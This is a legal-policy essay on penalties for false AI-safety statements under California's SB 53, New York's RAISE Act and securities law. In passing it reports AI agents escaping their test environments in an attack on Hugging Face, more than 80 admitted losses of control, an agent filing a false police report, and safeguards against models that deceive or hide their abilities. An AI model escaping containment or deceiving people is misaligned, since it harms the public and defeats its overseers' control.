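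Reviewers who read a dozen similar frameworks could also come to accept whatever most companies write, a habit that the boilerplate study suggests. The office could reduce this risk by publishing a list of what "in detail" requires for each of the ten topics and judging frameworks against that list instead of against one another. Incident reports are more urgent and could crowd out framework reviews, so separate staff for each would help.

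The office should publish its comments and the replies, because one letter could then influence every developer. The effect that Brown and colleagues found might be stronger in such a small industry, where the companies are all close rivals. The SEC waits at least 20 days before publishing, and 20 days would be a reasonable maximum here. With a five-month backlog like the SEC's, readers might not see the comments on a system card until the company had released its next model.

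*Secrets and security.* The statutes' grounds for redaction could also apply to developers' replies. The office would still need to see some passages in full to judge whether a redaction was necessary. Reviewers could read the most sensitive material, such as the questions in a nerve-agent test, at the developer's premises without taking a copy, so that hackers could not steal it from the state.

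The New York State Senate's text exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests, but it does not mention answers to questions about a framework. Those answers would be exempt only if they qualified under the general exemptions in the state's public-records law. Developers might therefore reply more guardedly, so the Legislature should add a specific exemption for the parts of an answer that a developer could lawfully redact.

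Publishing the comments could be dangerous. If a reviewer writes that a company has no protection against employees copying its model weights, publishing the letter would reveal the weakness to people who might exploit it. The office could withhold such a comment until the company fixed the problem, but for no longer than perhaps six months, so that a slow company couldn't keep it secret forever.

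New York should state as clearly as the SEC does that a review does not guarantee accuracy. Otherwise, developers will cite a closed review as proof that their statements were reasonable. A review should have more effect when it counts against a developer. If the office asks for the basis of a claim, and the developer finds none but keeps repeating the claim, it will have great difficulty invoking the good-faith exemption.

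Developers may object that such questions would gradually become a safety standard that the Legislature chose not to set. If the office asks every company what result would delay a release, a company with no answer will feel pressure to invent one. This drawback is probably unavoidable, because it is hard to make a company describe its safety practices in detail without revealing gaps in them. The office can limit the pressure by asking what a company does and accepting "nothing" as a complete answer if the company publishes it.

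## Who can enforce, what a violation costs, and which other laws reach the same statements

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for a false statement. The California Legislature made the penalty recoverable in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General", and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations.

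California sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's limits are a tenth of the $10 million and $30 million in the original RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state's penalty section mentions court orders, so a developer could in theory pay the penalty and leave the false statement on its website.

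Having a single enforcer protects developers from opportunistic lawsuits and from conflicting court interpretations of a new law. But both attorneys general are elected officials with many other laws to enforce. Private suits over risk factors continued after the SEC lost interest in them, whereas if California's attorney general lost interest in SB 53, nobody else could enforce it.

### What one false sentence could cost

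Neither statute defines a "violation", so the penalty for a lie depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "We ran all six biology tests in our framework before release", when it ran only four. The developer repeats the claim in a launch post and two interviews and emails it to 40 business customers, for 44 statements in all. The system card stays online for 90 days, and 100,000 people read it.

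The last two columns compare California's maximum penalty with the annual revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer and with that of Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum | Share of $500 million | Share of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each false claim | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.00025% |
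| Each time the developer makes the claim | 44 | $44 million | $130 million | 8.8% | 0.011% |
| Each day the claim is online | 90 | $90 million | $268 million | 18% | 0.023% |
| Each reader | 100,000 | $100 billion | $300 billion | 20,000% | 25% |

Both statutes penalize a developer that "makes a statement" in violation of the clause, so the second row reflects the most natural reading. A judge might still treat the 40 identical emails as one statement, which would reduce the count to five. Counting by day fits the word "makes" poorly, and New York's legislature wrote a daily penalty elsewhere when it wanted one, setting $1,000 for each day a large developer operates without filing its disclosure statement. Counting by reader would almost certainly conflict with the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

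New York's figures also depend on the meaning of "subsequent violation", which might be the second false statement in the same lawsuit, as the table assumes, or only one that follows an earlier court finding. On the latter reading, 44 statements in a first lawsuit would cost at most $44 million, the same as in California.

Skipping the two tests also breached the framework, a separate violation that adds at least another $1 million to the maximum penalty. The total is still small for Alphabet, which takes in about $44 million an hour.

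### When lying would still pay

A penalty discourages a rational company from lying only if its expected cost is higher than the gain from the lie. Suppose that admitting to the skipped tests would have delayed the release by a week and cost the company 1% of that week's revenue. Suppose also that the company has a 10% chance of being penalized, and that a court would impose the maximum.

The developer at the threshold earns about $9.6 million a week, so the lie saves it $96,000. The expected penalty for one violation is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, which is just enough to make honesty the better choice.

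Alphabet earns about $7.7 billion a week, so the same lie would save it $77 million. The expected penalty is still $100,000 for one violation, and $4.4 million for 44, which is less than 6% of the gain. The lie would become unprofitable at about 770 violations.

The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, which a delayed model might hardly affect. But the result doesn't depend much on their exact values, because the gain from a lie grows with the size of the business while the maximum penalty is fixed. The chance of getting caught matters just as much. If it fell to 1%, the expected penalty would be only $10,000, and even the smaller developer would profit from lying.

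These sums count only the fine. A developer that lied about biological weapons would also have legal bills, and it might lose customers and some of its best researchers. For a company that sells to hospitals and governments, the loss of trust could easily cost more than $1 million. But the threat of losing trust is a stronger deterrent when competitors have a better record, and trust is lost only if the lie comes out.

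A legislature could fix the mismatch by tying the maximum penalty to revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with Alphabet's revenue, 3% would be $12 billion.

### Sanctions under securities law

The SEC's standard penalty is similar to California's. In the most serious class of cases, a federal court can fine a company a little over $1 million per violation. But the court can instead set the penalty at the company's gain, if that is larger, and can separately order the company to give up its profits. In the example, Alphabet could face a penalty of $77 million instead of $1 million. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to deter the lie, so even $77 million would be too low.

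Private securities lawsuits often cost companies more. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder suit over the Google+ privacy bug, 350 times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. This comparison slightly overstates how well private lawsuits penalize false statements, because companies settle some weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial, and current shareholders bear much of the cost of compensating the others.

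Securities law can also penalize individuals. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that, as far as they know, a periodic report contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's procedures for getting the right information to the people who write the report. An officer who willfully makes a false certification under the Act's criminal provision faces up to 20 years in prison. The SEC can ask a court to bar people from running public companies.

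Nobody has to sign an AI framework or a transparency report. Requiring a signature would prompt more checking inside the company, though it wouldn't improve the tests themselves. An executive who must personally certify that all six tests took place will probably ask the head of testing to confirm it in writing, and the head of testing will ask whoever ran them. If only four took place, one of them should notice.

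### How a false statement would come to light

Outsiders can't discover the two missing tests by using the model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "enforcement gap" in laws on training data. For instance, questioning a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Verification may therefore depend on complaints from people who know a disclosure is wrong, such as the workers who prepared the data. The same should be true of safety tests, where the people who know are mostly the developer's own staff.

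SB 53 bans retaliation against some of these people, whom it calls *covered employees*. An employee who reports a violation or a serious danger is protected if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the report was right, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The procedural rules also favor the employee. An employee who sues must show that the report was a contributing factor in an action such as a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily reinstate the employee, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The court can also make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

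Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it.

The protection has gaps, though:

- *Few people qualify.* A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes the tester who knows that two tests never ran, but not the marketing writer whose manager told her to write "six". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.
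- *Few people may receive the report.* The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and outside researchers. It even leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports.
- *There is no reward.* An employee who wins gets relief from retaliation and perhaps legal fees, but no share of any penalty.

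California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly makes up for this. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. The marketing writer therefore has some protection if she tells the attorney general about the false sentence, but much less if she tells a newspaper.

The SEC does pay rewards. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. The largest award so far was about $279 million, in 2023. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer.

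Copying this program into SB 53 would achieve little at the current penalties. The program pays an award only when a case produces more than $1 million, and a case over one SB 53 violation could never exceed that amount. Even without that minimum, the employee would get at most $300,000. Many AI researchers have company shares worth several times that, and would risk their careers by coming forward.

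New York's bill had a whistleblower section when it was introduced in 2025, but the rewritten act has none, as Morrison Foerster points out. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. But New York gave up a rule written for this subject, which would have required developers to build an internal reporting channel. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so many of their employees will have SB 53's protection anyway.

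OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A company that learns about its own failures from outsiders will make false statements without knowing it, and no whistleblower could report them because nobody inside would know they were false.

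### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, saying the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

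OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the model's safety report. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

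The critics rejected both parts of the defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents weren't ambiguous. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

The dispute involves two possible violations, breaching the framework and misleading the public. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI breached it, and good faith is no defense. A court would have to decide what the framework's words meant, and a company that drafts its own rules shouldn't benefit much from drafting them unclearly. OpenAI has a better defense against the charge of misleading the public, because it disclosed how it read the framework and which tests it relied on. Readers promptly disagreed with OpenAI's reading, and the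 disclosure gave them the information they needed to do so.

The attorney general would also need to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model. If he won on the breach alone, the maximum penalty would be $1 million.

His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Secrecy at this stage is normal and fair to the company, but it meant that The Midas Project, which had no right to sue, could not find out whether anyone was acting on its complaint.

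### The cases against OpenAI

State officials have since pursued OpenAI under older laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit includes claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In late September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The case mainly concerns ChatGPT's safety for its users, not catastrophic risk, but it shows that other state laws can reach an executive whom SB 53 can't.

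Later in June, a coalition of state attorneys general was asking OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, several states wrote to the company again. Their 4 August letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated.

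California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta said his team was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

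On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. Much of his complaint reads like a case under the false-statement clause. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to the California Attorney General's Office, these statements were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and did not follow its own internal policies. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

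No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. If other labs had similar failures, that would be a good reason to investigate them too, but it wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances any more accurate.

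The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute but not SB 53, although SB 53 was a year old by then and was written to address false statements about AI safety.

### Why an older law was more attractive

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It has several advantages over SB 53 for the state.

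The Unfair Competition Law applies whether or not the statement concerns catastrophic risk, and regardless of the model's size. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so under SB 53 the state would have to argue how the episode related to a catastrophe. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it would only have to show that the public was likely to be deceived.

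A court can also order the company to stop, and the state has asked for such an order. Public nuisance law is broader because it covers dangerous conduct whether or not anyone made a false statement.

The penalty per violation is smaller, at up to $2,500, but courts have been willing to count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which is roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The court counted written marketing materials but threw out the penalties for sales conversations because there was no evidence of what the salespeople had said. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million Californians who received a false assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Reaching that figure under SB 53 would take 2,500 separate statements.

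SB 53's good-faith exemption is a weak defense against an unfair-competition claim. California courts don't allow these claims over conduct that another statute specifically permits, a rule the state's supreme court set out in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). A developer could therefore argue that SB 53 permits honest and reasonable mistakes. But the exemption only makes "this subdivision" inapplicable, and the act makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws.

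California's unfair-competition law prohibits "unlawful" practices, meaning those that violate some other law. The attorney general could therefore base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of SB 53 and ask for an injunction, a remedy SB 53 doesn't mention.

### Lawsuits by private groups

The Unfair Competition Law also lets district attorneys, some city attorneys and certain private plaintiffs sue. Four days before Bonta filed his case, four nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one company, including one in which an agent filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want the court to halt further development.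 That is far more than anyone could win under the false-statement clause.

The nonprofits may lack standing to sue, in which case a court wouldn't reach their arguments about AI. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, as long as it didn't do so just to create a lawsuit. The nonprofits would have to show something similar for each company. A private plaintiff can win an injunction or its own money back, but not penalties.

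Whether a private group could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law based on a violation of SB 53 is an open question. The word "only" in SB 53 limits who can seek the act's civil penalty, which such a suit wouldn't seek. California courts have allowed similar suits based on other statutes that individuals can't enforce directly. Developers would argue that the Legislature deliberately chose a single enforcer. If courts allowed such a suit, a competitor that lost sales because of a false safety claim would probably be a better plaintiff than a charity, since lost sales easily count as lost money.

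### When a developer sells shares

Federal securities law applies to any AI developer that raises money from investors, whether or not it is listed on an exchange. It covers start-ups with revenue below $500 million, which face no penalty under the AI statutes. It also applies to OpenAI's private share sales.

A company takes on more liability when it offers shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do on 26 October 2026. If a company's registration statement falsely claims that it tests every frontier model before release, buyers can sue under Section 11 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover initial offerings. If investors bought 100 million shares at $100, and the shares were worth $70 when they sued, damages could reach $3 billion. The company could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the false statement caused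 part of the fall.

Claims about AI that a company might once have made in a blog post now carry this risk. For example, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing states that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. Investors could well consider that figure material.

The right to sue will matter more to Anthropic's investors than to most investors. The company's structure gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). Shareholders who think management has misled them about safety won't be able to vote management out.

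For companies that are already listed, such as Alphabet and Meta, materiality is the harder part to prove. Google's models are one part of a business that also includes search advertising and YouTube. A lie about a model's biology tests might not significantly change an investor's view of Alphabet, though it could matter a great deal to investors in a company that sells only models.

The statement doesn't have to appear in a securities filing, as the surviving claim over SolarWinds' website showed. A system card on a public website could be treated the same way if investors read it or news reports about it.

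### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has brought cases over *AI washing*, the practice of exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC said Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data to make predictions with AI. In 2025, the agency and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company, with raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, contract workers overseas did most of the work by hand.

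All three companies allegedly overstated what their technology could do, and none of these cases involved safety. A developer that lies about catastrophic risk will usually understate what its model can do, for instance by claiming that it can't help anyone build a weapon. Investors don't necessarily lose from that lie, because a more capable model may be worth more.

The cases are a better precedent for claims about safeguards. If untrue, the statement "Our monitoring catches agents that leave the test environment" exaggerates what a system does, as Nate allegedly did. Investors would also care if the monitoring failed, because an agent's escape could bring lawsuits and stop a product launch.

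### New York's Martin Act

New York's attorney general can use the Martin Act of 1921, a state securities law with no equivalent of the good-faith exemption. The act covers securities sold in or from New York, which includes many private funding rounds. In a civil case the state doesn't have to prove scienter. The attorney general can also bring criminal charges. New York's highest court has held that private investors have no right to sue under the act.

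Its use against ExxonMobil shows what a similar case about AI might look like. New York accused the company of telling investors that it planned for one future cost of carbon emissions while using lower figures internally. After a trial in 2019, the judge ruled for Exxon, finding that the state had not proved that the difference would have misled a reasonable investor, partly because the figures had little effect on the financial results that investors cared about. He added that he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for climate change.

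Even if an attorney general proved that a developer told the public one probability of disaster and its own board another, the developer could argue under the Martin Act, as Exxon did, that the difference didn't matter to investors. That defense wouldn't work under the RAISE Act, where the effect on investors is irrelevant.

### People who don't own shares

Securities law measures harm by share price, so a serious lie about safety can count as harmless. The 1995 reforms make this worse when a price recovers, because they cap damages under Rule 10b-5 at the difference between what the investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. Suppose an investor pays $100 a share and the price falls to $80 when the company admits that its safeguards failed. If the price soon recovers and averages $98 over the 90 days, the investor can claim at most $2 a share. If the price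 never falls, the investor can claim nothing, however dangerous the failure was.

The law can also give developers a reason to stay silent. If a developer hides a flaw in its safeguards and quietly fixes it a year later, its shareholders may be better off than if it had told them about the flaw, but everyone else will have been exposed for that year to a risk they didn't know about.

If the flaw did contribute to the deaths of 60 people, a securities settlement would go to investors who had bought shares at an inflated price. A penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act wouldn't compensate the victims' families either. They would have to bring ordinary injury claims and prove that the model was one of the causes.

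## Whether liability makes developers say less, and what free-speech law allows

Bigger fines, private lawsuits and executive signatures would all make false statements riskier for a company, but they would also make true statements riskier, because a company can't be sure a court will agree with it about what was misleading. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, some online commenters objected that the false-statement clause already gave AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. One reply was that the act also requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, so they can't stay completely silent. They can still decline to discuss the subject outside those documents, such as in podcast interviews.

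### Three ways to reduce the risk

Developers can most easily cut speech that no law requires. Suppose a researcher drafts a blog post explaining that her company's monitoring misses some kinds of deception. If the post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the company SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is $1,000. A launch post that helps sell a model is worth far more than that, so the company will publish it. The researcher's post earns nothing, so the cost of having a lawyer check it may be enough to stop its publication. The clause could therefore discourage candor more than marketing, even though marketing is more likely to contain false assurances.

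The clause applies to people who exaggerate a danger as well as those who deny it. The good-faith exemption protects honest and reasonable statements of both kinds, but a cautious company may say nothing rather than rely on a defense it would probably have to prove.

A developer can also weaken its framework, for example by replacing "we will run six tests" with "we will test appropriately". The incentive to do this comes mainly from the duty to comply with the framework, which has no good-faith exemption. Repealing the false-statement clause would leave most of that incentive in place.

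A developer can also respond to liability by warning of everything. A framework that lists 200 ways a model might fail is hard to call misleading, but it is also hard to use. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) examined the warnings that companies publish to qualify for the securities safe harbor. Companies at greater risk of a lawsuit published more warnings. They also updated them more and made them more readable, so the extra text wasn't all padding. But when the risk fell, they didn't remove the warnings. If AI developers behave the same way, a legislature that set penalties too high could not make the documents shorter again by lowering the penalties.

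### Evidence that lawsuits discourage disclosure

Securities researchers have tested the objection by looking at what companies publish when lawsuits become easier or harder to bring. They mostly count earnings forecasts, which are voluntary.

The 1995 reform that created the safe harbor reduced the legal risk of forecasting. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the reform. More of the companies issued forecasts afterwards, and the average number of forecasts rose. The companies most likely to be sued increased their forecasting the most, and the forecasts were no less accurate than before.

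A press release from Stanford Business School (1998) gives more detail from an earlier version, which covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts issued in 1994 and 1996. Most of the additional forecasts were either long-range good news or short-range bad news.

This finding supports the objection, but the reform applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected companies for comparison. Technology companies might have forecast more in 1996 even without the reform. The SEC saw no significant increase among companies generally, but both findings could be right, because the study covered industries that were particularly worried about lawsuits.

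*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) studied companies that investors had sued in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, a company was less likely to issue an earnings forecast or hold an earnings conference call. The forecasts it did issue had shorter horizons and were less likely to contain numbers, and any numbers came in wider ranges. The forecasts were as accurate as before, so the companies had not become worse at forecasting. They seem to have concluded that issuing forecasts gets a company into trouble.

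Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure fell but questioned what that shows. Companies that investors have just sued have usually also had bad news, which could itself make managers more guarded. Sued companies may also cut back on only some kinds of disclosure. In 654 later cases, they issued fewer forecasts of good news but warned of bad news more often and earlier. A similar change would be good in AI, since developers would boast less about their safeguards and admit more often that they had failed.

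*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018), the most ambitious study supporting the objection, examines *derivative lawsuits*, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board of directors to sue before they could sue. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members would be defendants.

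The states passed their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare companies incorporated in states that had such a law with companies elsewhere at the same time. The forecast data had 30,873 observations, each covering one company in one year, from 1998 to 2007. After a state passed the law, its companies issued more forecasts, made more voluntary filings and wrote longer discussions of their results. They published more good news and more bad news, and their forecasts became more precise.

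Bourveau and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that the laws cut derivative lawsuits by a third. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) checked this estimate in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*. They found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative lawsuits between 1996 and 2015, and no effect on voluntary disclosure. If they are right, the laws did not change the litigation risk whose effect Bourveau and colleagues set out to measure, and something else must explain their results.

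### Evidence that lawsuits encourage disclosure

A 1999 ruling by the Ninth Circuit provides a better test. It required investors to set out facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", a stricter standard than other federal appeals courts used. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), class actions then fell by 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere. Joel Houston and three other researchers matched 467 companies there with 467 similar companies outside it and followed them for four years before and after the ruling.

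Before the ruling, the western companies made about as many forecasts as the others. Three years after it, they averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. If fear of lawsuits kept companies quiet, the western companies should have started to say more after the ruling rather than less.

The dot-com crash hit California hard in those years, which might explain part of the gap. But western companies became more likely to issue forecasts after the Supreme Court's *Tellabs* decision made lawsuits easier again in the west in 2007, and a regional recession can't easily explain both changes.

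*Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling stopped people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in U.S. courts. The companies that gained the most protection from the ruling disclosed less of both good and bad news.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

The studies disagree partly because lawsuits can have opposite effects on disclosure. The American Accounting Association quotes Houston and his colleagues as saying that lawsuits over misstatements discourage companies from speaking, while lawsuits over insufficient disclosure encourage them to speak. Investors who lose money often complain that the company should have warned them sooner. A company that releases bad news early can avoid a sudden fall in its share price and the lawsuit that follows.

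The false-statement clause only discourages disclosure. A developer gets no legal advantage from volunteering bad news in a blog post, and it doesn't violate the clause by saying nothing. Encouragement to disclose has to come from the duties to publish a framework and a transparency report, which cover only certain topics and are easy to satisfy with vague language. The evidence from the Ninth Circuit ruling, which is the most convincing evidence against the objection that liability makes developers say less, therefore applies poorly to these laws.

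The evidence for the objection doesn't transfer well either. It comes from securities law, where a single class action can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and any law firm with a client can file one. SB 53 has one enforcer and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A company's actual earnings also show within months whether its forecast was right, while nobody may ever learn whether a model could have helped someone make a pathogen. And researchers can average out the odd decisions of individual chief executives across hundreds of companies, but not across about a dozen AI developers.

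At its current penalties, the clause probably discourages little beyond some voluntary disclosure. Tying the penalty to revenue or letting private groups sue would considerably strengthen the objection that liability makes developers say less. A legislature that took either step would need to require more disclosure at the same time, or the added liability would fall mostly on developers who volunteer information.

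### What developers changed in their frameworks

If liability makes developers promise less, their frameworks should have become weaker as SB 53 approached. Some did, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several commitments that companies had weakened without clearly explaining why.

The timing and the published reasons don't point clearly to the law, however:

- *OpenAI, April 2025.* The company stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the subject through its other policies. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. SB 53 did not yet contain a false-statement clause.
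- *xAI, August 2025.* The clause was already in the bill when xAI removed its capability thresholds, but the release of Grok 4 had given the company a more immediate reason.
- *Anthropic, February 2026.* Two months after publishing its separate compliance framework, the company rewrote its older Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

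Anthropic's separate compliance document fits the objection best. A company that must comply with whatever it calls its framework has good reason to put its more ambitious promises somewhere else. But moving them avoids only the duty to comply, because the false-statement clause also covers voluntary policies. Since Anthropic had already separated the two documents, SB 53 gave it less reason to weaken the voluntary one.

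Competition is the more obvious explanation for what OpenAI and Anthropic did, and both mentioned it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry with no change in the law. But a company is unlikely to announce that it deleted a promise because its lawyers feared a fine, so the published reasons can't rule out legal exposure as a reason.

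Better evidence may come from the justifications that SB 53 now requires for material changes. Researchers could also check whether companies weaken their binding documents faster than their voluntary ones. They should if fear of penalties is the cause, whereas competition should weaken both kinds at about the same rate.

### Penalties for false statements under the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits both what a state can stop people from saying and what it can make them say. The first limit is the smaller obstacle for false-statement provisions. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the amendment doesn't protect *commercial speech*, such as advertising, if it is misleading. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, but the justices distinguished that law from bans on fraud and on lying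 to government officials. A developer that lies in its confidential summaries to the state would therefore have a weak free-speech defense.

Safety claims to the public are a harder case, because they can be part of a political debate as well as a sales pitch. California's supreme court considered similar statements in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered critics of working conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters, including some to newspapers and universities. The court held, by four votes to three, that these could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

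"We ran all six biology tests" is a factual claim like those Nike made. A chief executive's statement at a Senate hearing that "AI is not going to wipe out humanity" is closer to political opinion. The false-statement clause could cover both if the executive was talking about his own company's models. Because the clause also penalizes careless errors, applying it to the executive's statement would be hard to defend. A court could avoid this problem by limiting the clause to specific factual claims, which are also the easiest to prove false.

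### Compelled opinions about risk

Many tools a legislature might borrow from securities law would make developers say more, and the Ninth Circuit has been suspicious of such requirements. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. The court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on contested political questions.

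The court applied *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The court suggested that the state could have asked whether a company moderated certain kinds of content without making the company define those kinds. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

The court drew a more detailed line on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws that Newsom signed in 2023. The plaintiffs included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, according to Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. A divided panel treated three requirements differently:

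- Companies must report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court upheld this for now, as factual commercial speech.
- They would have had to report emissions from suppliers, customers and others that they don't control. The court found this probably unconstitutional.
- They would also have had to publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances. The court found this probably unconstitutional too.

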